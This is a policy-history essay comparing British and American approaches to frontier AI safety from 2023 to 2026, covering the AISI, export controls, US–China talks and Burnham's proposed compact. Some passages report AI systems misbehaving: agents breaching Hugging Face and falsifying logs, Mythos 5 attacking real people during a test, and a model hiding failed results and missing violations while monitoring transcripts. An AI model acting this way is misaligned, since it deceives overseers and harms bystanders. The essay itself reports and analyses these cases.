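In November 2023 the Biden administration signed the Bletchley Declaration alongside China while restricting China's access to chips. Biden met Xi Jinping near San Francisco on 15 November, the same week that the tightened chip controls took effect, and they agreed that their governments should discuss the risks of advanced AI.

These policies were compatible because they addressed different dangers. American officials wanted the chip controls to keep computing power from the Chinese armed forces and preserve the American lead. The declaration addressed accidents and misuse, which could hurt Americans whichever country was ahead, and it required no change to the controls. The lead also made talking less risky. Jeffrey Ding, an expert on Chinese technology, told Henshall that ChatGPT sometimes outperformed the chatbot of the Chinese company Baidu even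 on prompts written in Chinese.

Washington gave priority to restricting its rivals and coordinating with its allies in the G7, and treated talks with Beijing as an addition. Robert Trager told Henshall that many people in the American government hoped export restrictions would be enough to govern AI, and that there were "real reasons to question that". Restrictions can slow a rival's progress, but they don't give it a reason to build AI carefully.

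Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells are more hopeful about safety policies that start domestically. They point out that states gave up their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated a treaty. Biden's reporting duty could have been a similar first step, since a model that helps terrorists make a pathogen also endangers China. The chip controls could hardly lead to a treaty in this way, because they are meant to protect against China.

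The promised talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials told reporters beforehand that Washington's technology policies were not up for negotiation. The American delegation raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and did not hold a second round before Biden left office. In November 2024, however, he and Xi agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons.

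The Lima agreement was narrow, but it addressed a danger to everyone, and Washington made it directly with its main rival. The Geneva talks show Washington's priorities more clearly because the two framings conflicted there. Beijing wanted to discuss the chip controls, and Washington kept them. The administration believed in both policies but was willing to pursue safety with China only where it didn't weaken the American position.

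### The repeal

Donald Trump repealed the order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, along with many other Biden measures that he called harmful. The Republican platform had promised the repeal the previous summer. The Bureau of Industry and Security had proposed a permanent reporting rule for the companies in September 2024 but had not adopted it, and Congress had not passed the legislation that Harris asked for in London. The legal duty to report therefore lasted about a year. The American institute survived and was later renamed.

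Trump could revoke Biden's executive order with a signature, but that only partly explains why it did not last. The chip controls were also the work of the executive branch, and Trump left the October 2023 rules in place the day he revoked Biden's order. The British institute was not created by statute either, and it outlasted the Conservative government that founded it. Policies like these survive a change of government if the next one agrees with them. In the terms of securitization theory, Republicans and Democrats had both accepted that China was a threat, but Biden had not persuaded Republicans that AI was a hazard that government should monitor.

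The repeal does not clearly show that Trump rejected safety testing, though, because the order also contained Biden's policies on civil rights and labour, which Trump opposed for other reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes a 2026 order, number 14409, that sets some similar tasks. It treats frontier models as potentially dangerous and seeks early government oversight of them, this time on a voluntary basis.

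## How Britain moved towards Washington after 2023

Sunak and Biden both left office within fifteen months of the Bletchley summit. Labour won the British election of July 2024 under Keir Starmer, and Donald Trump returned to the White House in January 2025. Starmer's ministers kept the institute Sunak had founded. They were less attached to other parts of his policy, and some people in their party thought Washington was the reason.

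### Seoul and Paris

The group of partner countries began to shrink while Sunak and Biden were still in office. At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the leaders' declaration had the same signatories as the Bletchley testing agreement. China took part in the ministers' session the following day but did not sign the ministers' statement either. One Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, and fifteen other companies promised to publish safety plans for their frontier models.

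The positions were reversed in Paris in February 2025, when China and some sixty others signed the French hosts' statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI but Britain and the United States did not. The French had renamed the event the AI Action Summit, and the statement covered subjects such as access, jobs and energy use.

Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and that hand-wringing over safety would not win the future. He criticised European regulation of American technology companies. He also warned against partnerships with authoritarian states, and his mention of subsidised 5G equipment pointed to China. His speech fits the rivalry framing but adds overregulation as a danger.

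London gave a different reason for not signing. Computing's *UK’s AI Safety Institute drops ‘safety’* quotes its complaint that the statement lacked "practical clarity" on global governance, and officials added that the statement did not deal properly with national security. Vance thought governments worried too much about AI's dangers, whereas London objected that the statement covered them too little. Starmer's spokesman denied knowing Washington's reasons. Britain did sign separate agreements in Paris on sustainability and cybersecurity.

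The denial is plausible, because the Paris statement had drifted away from the catastrophic risks that Britain had put on the agenda in 2023. The complaint about clarity is less convincing, because Britain had sponsored the Bletchley Declaration, which set no standards. Refusing to sign also had an obvious benefit in Washington three weeks after Trump's inauguration. An unnamed Labour MP told the Guardian that Britain had little room to do anything but follow the Americans, and that American companies might stop working with AISI if London seemed too restrictive, though this is only one person's opinion. Britain could have refused out of loyalty to the Bletchley agenda or to please Trump, and the refusal alone doesn't show which.

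### From safety to security

On 14 February, three days after Vance's speech, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He announced the change at a conference on defence and foreign policy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as a recent example of how suddenly AI could advance.

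The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* said the institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech. The institute kept its work on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, and gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, to study crimes such as the use of AI to make child sexual abuse images.

Kyle nevertheless said in the same press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ian Hogarth, still its chair, said it had focused on security from the start, and a ministerial statement published by UK Parliament refers to priorities the team had "always focussed on". This is partly true, because intelligence officials had advised the unit since 2023. But AISI's early priorities had included bias, and Fortune (2025) pointed out that it had looked at AI's potential to manipulate public opinion.

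The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute was "deeply concerned" about the loss of work on bias and could not tell whether the government still had a plan for such harms. Ten days after the announcement, Kyle (2025) answered in a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee that other programmes in his department dealt with these harms.

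In the same letter, Kyle still treated loss of control as a risk. *Computing* had reported that the institute would drop "the risks of AI" in favour of cybersecurity and crime, but Kyle cited the *International AI Safety Report* and wrote that dangers might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them. He said that Britain could not afford to ignore this possibility. He is therefore unlikely to have adopted Vance's view of safety.

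The larger change was in whom the institute was supposed to protect. In 2023 its mission was to minimise surprise to "the UK and humanity". Kyle now spoke of British citizens "and those of our allies", and of people who might use AI against "our institutions, democratic values, and way of life". This language is much closer to ordinary securitization. The press release also announced a partnership with Anthropic to improve public services and help the economy grow, so ministers were seeking help from a company whose models their institute tested.

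The American institute also lost the word "safety" nearly four months later, in June 2025, when the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It continued to test models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. Lutnick also told it to look for hidden weaknesses and foreign influence in adversaries' AI systems, and to resist what he considered burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. AISI had no such instructions, and Kyle had asked it to test models "wherever they come from, open or closed". The British change came first, so London cannot have copied the American one, though it may have been responding to the new mood in Washington.

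### Labour's postponed law

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. The government repeated the aim that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its plans for the parliamentary session, but named no bill. Ministers were reportedly considering whether to require companies to submit models to AISI for testing, which would have made their 2023 promise legally binding.

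Such a duty had a practical justification. *MPs on AI* (Rowe, 2024) reported that a committee of MPs had found that AISI could not get some developers' models for testing before release. Voluntary access was therefore failing in some cases, even while the White House supported it.

In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had delayed the bill, which they had hoped to publish before Christmas. Labour sources told the paper that the government wanted to align with the Trump administration and was reluctant to make Britain less attractive to AI companies. The government replied that it remained committed to legislation and was refining its proposals. In June the Guardian reported a further delay of at least a year because Kyle wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

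The bill had still not appeared a year later. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a question in Parliament on 16 June 2026 about "the promised AI Bill".

This delay is a stronger sign of American influence than the refusal in Paris. Sunak had never wanted a law, but Labour had promised voters one and then delayed it as Washington turned against regulation. Copyright complicates this explanation, because British artists and publishers were fighting the government over it for reasons unrelated to Trump. American pressure, or the expectation of it, probably explains the first delay better than the second.

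### The June 2026 directive

AISI's voluntary access still worked well in the spring of 2026. In April Anthropic released Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to a small group of organisations so that they could fix weaknesses in their software. AISI tested successive versions. One test simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take human experts about 20 hours. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that the latest version succeeded in six of ten attempts and an earlier version in three. AISI had estimated in February that the cyber abilities of frontier models doubled every 4.7 months, and it now said publicly that the newest models had exceeded that trend.

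Britain's early access did not stay exclusive for long. Before the summer, Anthropic extended its programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries, according to the company's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

On 12 June the American government ordered Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Fable 5 was the version for the general public and had stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an export control directive that covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic turned both models off for all customers to comply. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official had confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the directive.

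The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely authority. Under that act, the Commerce Department can tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for a particular export. The department had often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. In June it apparently used one to impose a restriction covering all foreign nationals.

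The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way round Fable's safeguards. The company argued that the demonstration it had seen revealed only minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. It had a commercial interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check the claim because the government did not release its evidence. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* traced the alarm to warnings from Amazon and other companies. AISI had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, so the order shut out foreign experts who knew something about the problem.

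Four days into the block, a questioner in Parliament asked whether Britain's reliance on American companies had become a "critical vulnerability". The minister replied that developers respected AISI and "that is why it has early access", but the directive had just shown that their respect was not enough to guarantee access.

Lutnick began to relax the directive on 26 June, when he let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5. The partners were all American, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). He lifted the directive on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it. AISI was running tests with Mythos 5 in July.

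### The September request

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, AISI had not tested it. This was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release tests, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It then emerged that the White House had asked both companies to keep their new models from AISI until American authorities had tested them. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, citing Politico, attributes the request to the Office of the National Cyber Director. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. Nobody reported a legal order this time, but after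 June the companies had good reason to treat the request as more than a request.

A senior American official told Politico that the developers were American companies and that this was "our policy with every new frontier model". Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* explains that Washington wanted to secure American systems before it let partners have the models. This position is defensible, because a model that finds weaknesses in software is dangerous to anyone who has not yet repaired theirs. But the same argument applies to British hospitals and banks, which remain exposed while their government waits for access.

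AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told MPs in a letter that his staff had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release that month. This fits the official's account if American testers had seen Astra first. De Zoete also wrote that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1, so the exclusion was not directed at Britain in particular.

The White House's role in the exclusion from Mythos 5.1 is less certain. Some British officials suspected it was behind the decision but had no confirmation, according to Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of a Financial Times report. Anthropic declined to comment to the Financial Times, but had said publicly that it was coordinating with the American government to widen access at home and abroad. Together with the official's remark about "every new frontier model",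 this makes an American request the most likely explanation. The Cabinet Office had already ordered an urgent assessment of what losing access to new models would mean.

The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, announced on 12 October that AISI would again be able to test leading models before release. The White House had changed its mind after he lobbied it, according to a Telegraph report repeated by LBC (*White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*). Narayan also credited a recent summit with King Charles that brought together ministers and technology executives. When Bloomberg asked how long the arrangement would last, he said that a country "reliant on someone else's technology" had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (NDTV Profit, *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*). He was confident of future tests but did not say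 that AISI had examined any of the models it had missed.

### The four questions after 2023

| | London, 2025–26 | Washington's limits on access, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger? | British citizens and those of allies | American national security and computer systems |
| From whom or what? | Criminals and other attackers; possibly the models themselves | Misuse of powerful models, especially for hacking |
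| What remedy? | Voluntary tests, with a law promised but not passed | American tests first, with access for others withheld until later |
| Who takes part? | Security agencies, companies, the US and other partners | American agencies and companies, then chosen allies |

London had moved closer to Washington on what was in danger and who should help, but not on the source of the danger. Its language also moved partly back towards that of Sunak's speeches. In September 2026 the government said that the risks "do not stop at national borders" and that no country could deal with them alone.

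The American measures don't fit the rivalry framing neatly. Chatham House sees anxiety about China's access behind them, but the June directive drew its line at American nationality, so it treated the British government the same as a Chinese company. Washington described the danger as a powerful model whose safeguards fail, which London had worried about since 2023.

Washington had also moved towards British methods. In an executive order of 2 June 2026, Trump asked companies to submit new models voluntarily for 30 days of testing before general release. The period was reportedly 90 days until companies lobbied against it. Hürriyet Daily News' *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Google gave the American government early access to its Gemini 4 Argon model that autumn. Both governments now wanted to examine frontier models before the public could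 use them, though neither had a general law requiring it, and they disagreed about whether an ally could examine the models at the same time.

### Warning others about an ally's models

Britain's credibility in warning other countries about frontier AI depends on knowing what the models can do. AISI can still test a publicly available model such as Opus 5.5 after release, like any customer, but by then attackers can use it too. It cannot test a restricted model such as Mythos 5.1 unless someone grants it access. Getting the next model late would also delay the government's search for vulnerabilities. Narayan said that two government pilots had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential ones.

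Dependence may also make a tester less candid, since an institute that wants access to the next model has a reason to soften its criticism of the last one, but the published evidence so far suggests otherwise. On 23 October, eleven days after Narayan's announcement, AISI published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), an unflattering study of an American model. It examined an incident from July in which Mythos 5, during one of AISI's own cyber tests, attempted a supply-chain attack on real people who had nothing to do with the test. Such an attack reaches victims through software or services they rely on.

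The researchers reconstructed the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar behaviour in other companies' models. This is only a partial test of AISI's independence, because AISI had its own reasons to explain an accident in its own laboratory, and outsiders cannot know what it has chosen not to publish.

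Several Chinese developers release their models openly, so AISI can download and test them without permission. If Washington restricted access to American models again, British warnings would be based increasingly on Chinese ones, even if the American models were more dangerous. Beijing could then fairly say that a supposedly global warning was aimed at China.

Labour's missing law would have solved only part of this problem. Parliament could require a reluctant company to submit a model for testing before selling it in Britain, but it could not make the White House permit the test. If the White House refused, an American company would probably obey and stay out of the British market, and Britain would lose both the product and the chance to examine it.

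The reports of the White House request appeared the same week that Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, was at the United Nations offering Britain as an "honest broker" on AI. Other allies had been in a similar position since June. Early that month, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic had offered the European Union access to Mythos, but the directive removed that access within days. The European Commission responded that security was a common problem and the measures should not discriminate against partners.

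London had used similar language about common risks, but it settled its own case privately, and The Telegraph described the result as preferential access. British officials see American models earlier than most governments do. Other governments benefit only if AISI publishes what it finds, and the arrangement gives both Washington and the companies a way to punish AISI for publishing.

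## The Manchester Compact proposal and the US–China AI dialogue of 2026

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision, broke into several networks. In July, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that they did this during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide it. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) also cites reports of attacks on government bodies in Canada and the United States. The agents came from American laboratories and had acted unpredictably, so London and Washington had a reason to fear the technology itself, whatever they thought of China.

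### Burnham's first months

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July with other priorities. On 24 July he created an AI taskforce under Lord Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, to "transform public services and unlock growth". The UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government* names the Vaccine Taskforce as the model, as ministers had in 2023, and says almost nothing about danger. Ministers also moved AISI into the prime minister's office and let Narayan, the AI minister, attend Cabinet. Burnham later admitted that he "had to be persuaded" to give an AI minister that seat, according to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*.

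In September Burnham was still wary of sounding alarmed. On his way to the United Nations he told reporters that he and Trump both wanted a balance, and that neither wanted to become "a doom-monger about AI". Eastern Eye's *Burnham eyes UK leadership on AI ahead of first Trump meeting* notes that Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax", so the two agreed less than Burnham suggested.

In his speech on 22 September Burnham promised to make AI central to Britain's presidency of the G20, the group of large economies that includes the United States and China. He wanted "a single set of global principles and standards", according to NDTV's *UK To Put AI At Heart Of Its G20 Presidency In 2027* (2026). ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU para proteger "infraestructuras críticas"* (2026) reports that his precedent was the financial crisis of 2008, when small G20 working groups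 drew up principles for each country to apply.

The government had not decided what to do at home. At the Labour conference Narayan said he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". He argued that copyright law already made it illegal to develop a frontier language model in Britain. John Buyers, a lawyer whom Breese quotes, called this "overstating the position", because the law does not ban training, though developers who train on unlicensed material risk being sued by its owners. By 12 October Narayan's tone had changed, and in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026) he promised to "legislate wherever necessary" and called the safety of the British public his "non-negotiable priority".

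In the last week of November, a cyberattack forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take services offline. Burnham told MPs that the attack's speed and nature pointed to AI tools, though investigators had not established who was responsible. He also said organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Some of that increase may reflect victims looking harder for signs of AI. Tom Ough of UnHerd, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, wrote that only this attack and a letter from AISI had got the prime minister "truly exercised" about the subject.

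### AISI's letter

AISI's directors sent Burnham the letter on 29 November, and he had it published the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They wrote that companies now use AI to build their next models, which seems to be speeding up the work. As AI systems take on more of that work, people find it harder to monitor the systems and have less time to assess each new model. The directors did not know how far this would go, but said it might end in "recursive self-improvement", in which AI builds more capable AI without human involvement. They were "highly uncertain" but believed that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them".

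*UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports the figures behind the argument. OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. Anthropic reported that AI led 26% of its research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Both figures come from the companies, and nobody has audited them independently.

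AISI's own tests bear more directly on oversight. Its staff found that an OpenAI model, GPT-6.2 Astra, hid failed results from reviewers. When they asked it to review transcripts, it missed known safety violations in 19% of them. Oddly, that rose to 51% when it could also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Perhaps that reasoning made the violations look justified. In 85% of runs the model suspected that someone was testing it, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently outside one. These results matter if developers rely on models to check other models.

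Burnham spoke with more confidence than his advisers. He told MPs that the prospect of self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", and his office described a "dangerous tipping point". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* attributes the first phrase to AISI. In the transcript that the Labour MP Liam Byrne published (Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*), the phrase is Burnham's own comment between two quotations from the letter.

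### Four safeguards and a compact

Burnham presented his plan on 30 November to the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the House of Commons committees. He wanted governments to agree on four safeguards:

1. **Control.** AI does what people want, and people can tell when it is going wrong and step in.
2. **Transparency.** Developers tell governments and the public what they know about the risks, and report incidents quickly.
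3. **Independent verification.** Outside experts, perhaps working inside the companies, check that developers are managing the risks.
4. **AI for good.** Developers build AI for purposes such as science and medicine, and keep it away from people who would misuse it.

Burnham hoped to turn these into a "Manchester Compact" at the G20 summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027 (IBTimes UK, *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards*, 2026). AISI would publish proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December 2026. Burnham also offered AISI's expertise to other countries and created a Cabinet committee on AI, with himself as chair. He acknowledged that the world could not wait until the Manchester summit to act.

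*We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) cites another £500 million in the Budget. This was not simply an increase for AISI, because the money was for AI-powered cyber defences and protecting schools, hospitals and councils as well as testing frontier AI.

In securitization theory, Burnham made a securitizing move when, as prime minister, he cited his own experts and told Parliament that humanity might lose control of a technology and that nations must act urgently. But he asked for standards, incident reports and inspections, which are ordinary tools of risk management, and told MPs that he did not want to alarm anybody. He did not propose the exceptional step of stopping a company from training or releasing a model.

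### What Britain could not require

Byrne chairs the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, whose members come from three parties. Twelve days before Burnham's appearance, the committee had published *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report on the powers that the government lacked. The MPs praised AISI but wrote that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee access to a model before release, disclosure of incidents, or action by a company when AISI judged its model less safe than the company did. Developers had told the committee that they would not release unsafe models, but each set its own safety threshold and decided whether its own model met it.

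The MPs identified ten gaps. Several of them correspond to the safeguards that Burnham was about to ask of the whole G20:

| Burnham's safeguard | Gap in British law, according to the committee |
|---|---|
| Control | No power to restrict or halt unsafe development or deployment |
| Transparency | No duty to report incidents; weak protection for whistleblowers |
| Independent verification | No legal right of access to models; no independent check on companies' safety claims |
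| AI for good | Weak safeguards for models that nobody can recall once released |

The committee wanted an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session and a regulator separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a release or suspend a service. At first there would be little training to pause, because Britain, as Narayan himself had said, lacked the energy and data centres to build the most powerful systems, so the regulator's power over releases and services would matter more.

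On 30 November Burnham only "asked" companies to be transparent. He did promise to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which requires operators of essential services, such as power stations and data centres, to report serious attacks within 24 hours. Most of these operators are potential victims, and the bill would not oblige an AI developer to report that its agents had attacked somebody. The British government was therefore seeking international agreement on duties it had not imposed at home. This could embarrass it in negotiations, though a government may reasonably want to know what other countries will accept before it writes its own law.

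Byrne asked Burnham whether the companies would accept his principles, because Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence about how it used AI to keep AI safe. Burnham answered that people in the industry, including at Anthropic, had told him intervention was needed. Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, had published an essay that month proposing principles for AI legislation, including audits, independent evaluators and measures to manage the pace of development.

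### Washington's agreement with Beijing

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Afterwards the two governments announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for contacting each other about incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House calling the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Trump used "super intelligence" for AI in general because he disliked the word "artificial". The American name therefore doesn't show that he had accepted the warnings about superintelligence, which usually means a hypothetical AI that far surpasses people and might escape their control. He also wrote that Xi seemed to like the new term. China's foreign ministry replied that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China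 AI hotline?*, but kept its own term.

Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) reports that before the summit the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two sides had discussed a formal way to communicate about out-of-control AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups. Either could harm both countries. But the White House did not specify who would run the channel or which incidents would justify using it.

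Experts told VOA what the two governments would have to do next. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an agent breaking into computers in the other country was a likely reason to call. Each government would first need a system that made its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they told each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected them to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly about an incident involving the command of nuclear weapons.

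At home, Trump kept to voluntary measures. The day after the summit he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", CBS News reported. On 29 September he signed an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. He called it "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board.

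This weakens the channel to Beijing. If Triolo is right, Washington can pass on only what it learns from its companies, and the accord gives it no legal means of requiring them to share information.

### A safety channel beside a contest

Bessent's examples fit the shared-threat framing better than anything Trump said publicly about AI. Judged by its actions, Washington was more worried than Trump's language suggested. Although he called the danger a hoax, he had agreed to a hotline for it, and his government was already asking companies to submit new models for testing.

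An incident channel is also useful to governments that remain rivals. If an American AI agent accidentally shut down a Chinese hospital, Beijing would have to decide within hours whether Washington had ordered an attack. The worse their relations were, the more likely it would be to assume so. The channel reduces the risk of that mistake without slowing either country's AI programme. Washington and Moscow set up their hotline in 1963 for a similar reason, and both went on building nuclear weapons.

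None of the announced terms required Washington to give up an advantage. Trump did not want to share the American lead with China, according to VOA, and the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) describes winning the race as one of his top economic and security priorities. Washington appears to have added a safety channel to a contest it still intended to win. The channel was more than the Biden administration had got from its talks in Geneva. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suspected that it was close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow. He thought China was behind but close enough to believe it could catch up, which complicates any cooperation.

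The White House said that the next exchange would take place by November, and Beijing said in November. It is unclear whether it did.

### How far London repeated 2023

Much of Burnham's first half-year resembles Sunak's spring of 2023. Each prime minister started with a taskforce for growth and public services, heard from the heads of AI companies, and then warned Parliament or the public about a loss of human control. Each also planned a summit in England that would include China. Burnham credited Sunak with founding AISI, which he called a "global asset".

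Sunak, however, had warned about what models might do one day, while Burnham could point to agents that had already broken into outside systems. In 2023 ministers relied largely on company heads and outside researchers to understand the danger. By 2026 the government had tested the models itself, though its letter still relied on company figures for the speed of automation.

The proposed compact would also go further than the declaration governments signed at Bletchley, which described the risks and left each country to make its own policy. It would commit governments to incident reports and independent checks, if the four safeguards survived the negotiations. China was not part of the Bletchley agreement on outside testing.

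China belongs to the G20, so choosing that forum meant Burnham did not have to decide whether to invite it, the question that had divided Sunak's party. He also could not easily hold a second day for "like-minded" countries only, at least not under the G20's name.

Washington's position had changed more than London's. In 2023 the Biden administration competed with Sunak over whose safety agenda was broader. In September 2026 Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Burnham nevertheless told MPs that the world lacked guardrails, "to use President Trump's phrase".

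The four questions give these answers for the two capitals:

| | London, November 2026 | Washington, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What is in danger? | Human control of AI; British public services | The American lead; both countries' computer systems and infrastructure |
| From whom or what? | AI that improves itself; attackers who use AI | China catching up; rules that slow American companies; agents out of control and attackers outside any government |
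| What remedy? | Shared standards, incident reports and independent checks, with no new law on frontier AI yet | Faster development, a voluntary accord, a channel for incidents |
| Who takes part? | The G20, including China; AI companies | American companies; China, for talks and emergencies |

London's answers fit the shared-threat framing and mostly follow risk logic. Washington's column contains both framings, but only the channel and the dialogue fit the shared-threat one.

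### Could Britain be an honest broker?

Burnham had said in September that Britain could be an "honest broker" because it was close to the United States and had "decent relations" with China and India. Robert Booth of The Guardian, also quoted in The Week, compared this ambition to Harold Macmillan's wish to be a go-between for Kennedy and Khrushchev.

Beijing had reasons to doubt that Britain would be an "honest" mediator. On the day of his speech at the United Nations, Burnham announced a partnership between British and American defence officials to speed up military AI that would "enhance deterrence", according to The Business Times' *UK’s Burnham to announce new AI defence partnership with US*. In November Britain's National Cyber Security Centre told the country to prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, and said China was probably the best equipped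 to carry one out, the Cyprus Mail reported. Britain could still propose standards to China, but it was closer to the United States than a mediator usually is to either party.

Britain also has little to bargain with. It does not control the leading companies, and its market is much smaller than the European Union's. The White House's temporary block on foreign testers showed that even AISI's knowledge of the models depended on American consent. Ough thought Britain could gain leverage by concentrating on open models and building many more data centres. That would take years, and the Manchester summit was twelve months away.

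Britain's main assets are expertise and the ability to bring people together. The Associated Press estimates that AISI has about eight times the budget of its American counterpart. On 4 December, representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Nvidia joined King Charles for the publication of ten principles, including one that humans must always control AI. Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey's AI institute told the Associated Press that Britain was not leading the world in AI, "but we are a voice" (*King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles*, 2026).

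It was still unclear how the United States and China would respond. News agencies' reports on 30 November included no response from Beijing or the White House, and the Trump post that the Associated Press contrasted with Burnham's warning was from September. Trump and Xi had at least agreed to support each other's summits, and Xi planned to attend the one in Miami.

The Atlantic Council's *The G20 is moving forward on global AI governance* recounts how the American delegation stayed away from the Johannesburg summit in November 2025 and did not join its declaration, which called for "human-centered" AI, but many of the other members backed it anyway. Although the G20 can issue a declaration about development without Washington, a compact on frontier AI could hardly do much without the country whose companies build most of the leading models. Burnham may therefore have to choose between a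 text strict enough to matter and one that Trump would sign.

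## How far institutions, alliances and stakes explain the difference

Britain had four prime ministers between October 2022 and the end of 2026, and the United States had two presidents, so personalities are unlikely to explain the difference between London and Washington. Three other explanations are worth testing: the leaders work under different institutions, Britain is the junior partner in an alliance, and the two countries stood to lose very different amounts by slowing AI down. All three could be true, but they lead to different predictions, and each fails to fit at least one of the six cases.

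### Who could say no

A British prime minister with a majority in the House of Commons needs few people's permission to act. Under the royal prerogative, powers the monarch once exercised personally, ministers conduct foreign relations and can invite a foreign government to a summit without asking Parliament. Ministers must lay a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before ratifying it, but the Bletchley Declaration was not a treaty. They can also set up a unit inside a department, such as the Frontier AI Taskforce, without a new law. MPs had no separate vote on the Taskforce because Parliament approves each department's budget as a whole.

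More people can obstruct an American president than can obstruct a British prime minister. Congress is separate from the executive, often has a majority opposed to the president, and controls spending in much more detail than Parliament does. Since 2011, for example, Congress has barred NASA from spending money on bilateral projects with the Chinese government without special clearance, and British ministers face no comparable rule.

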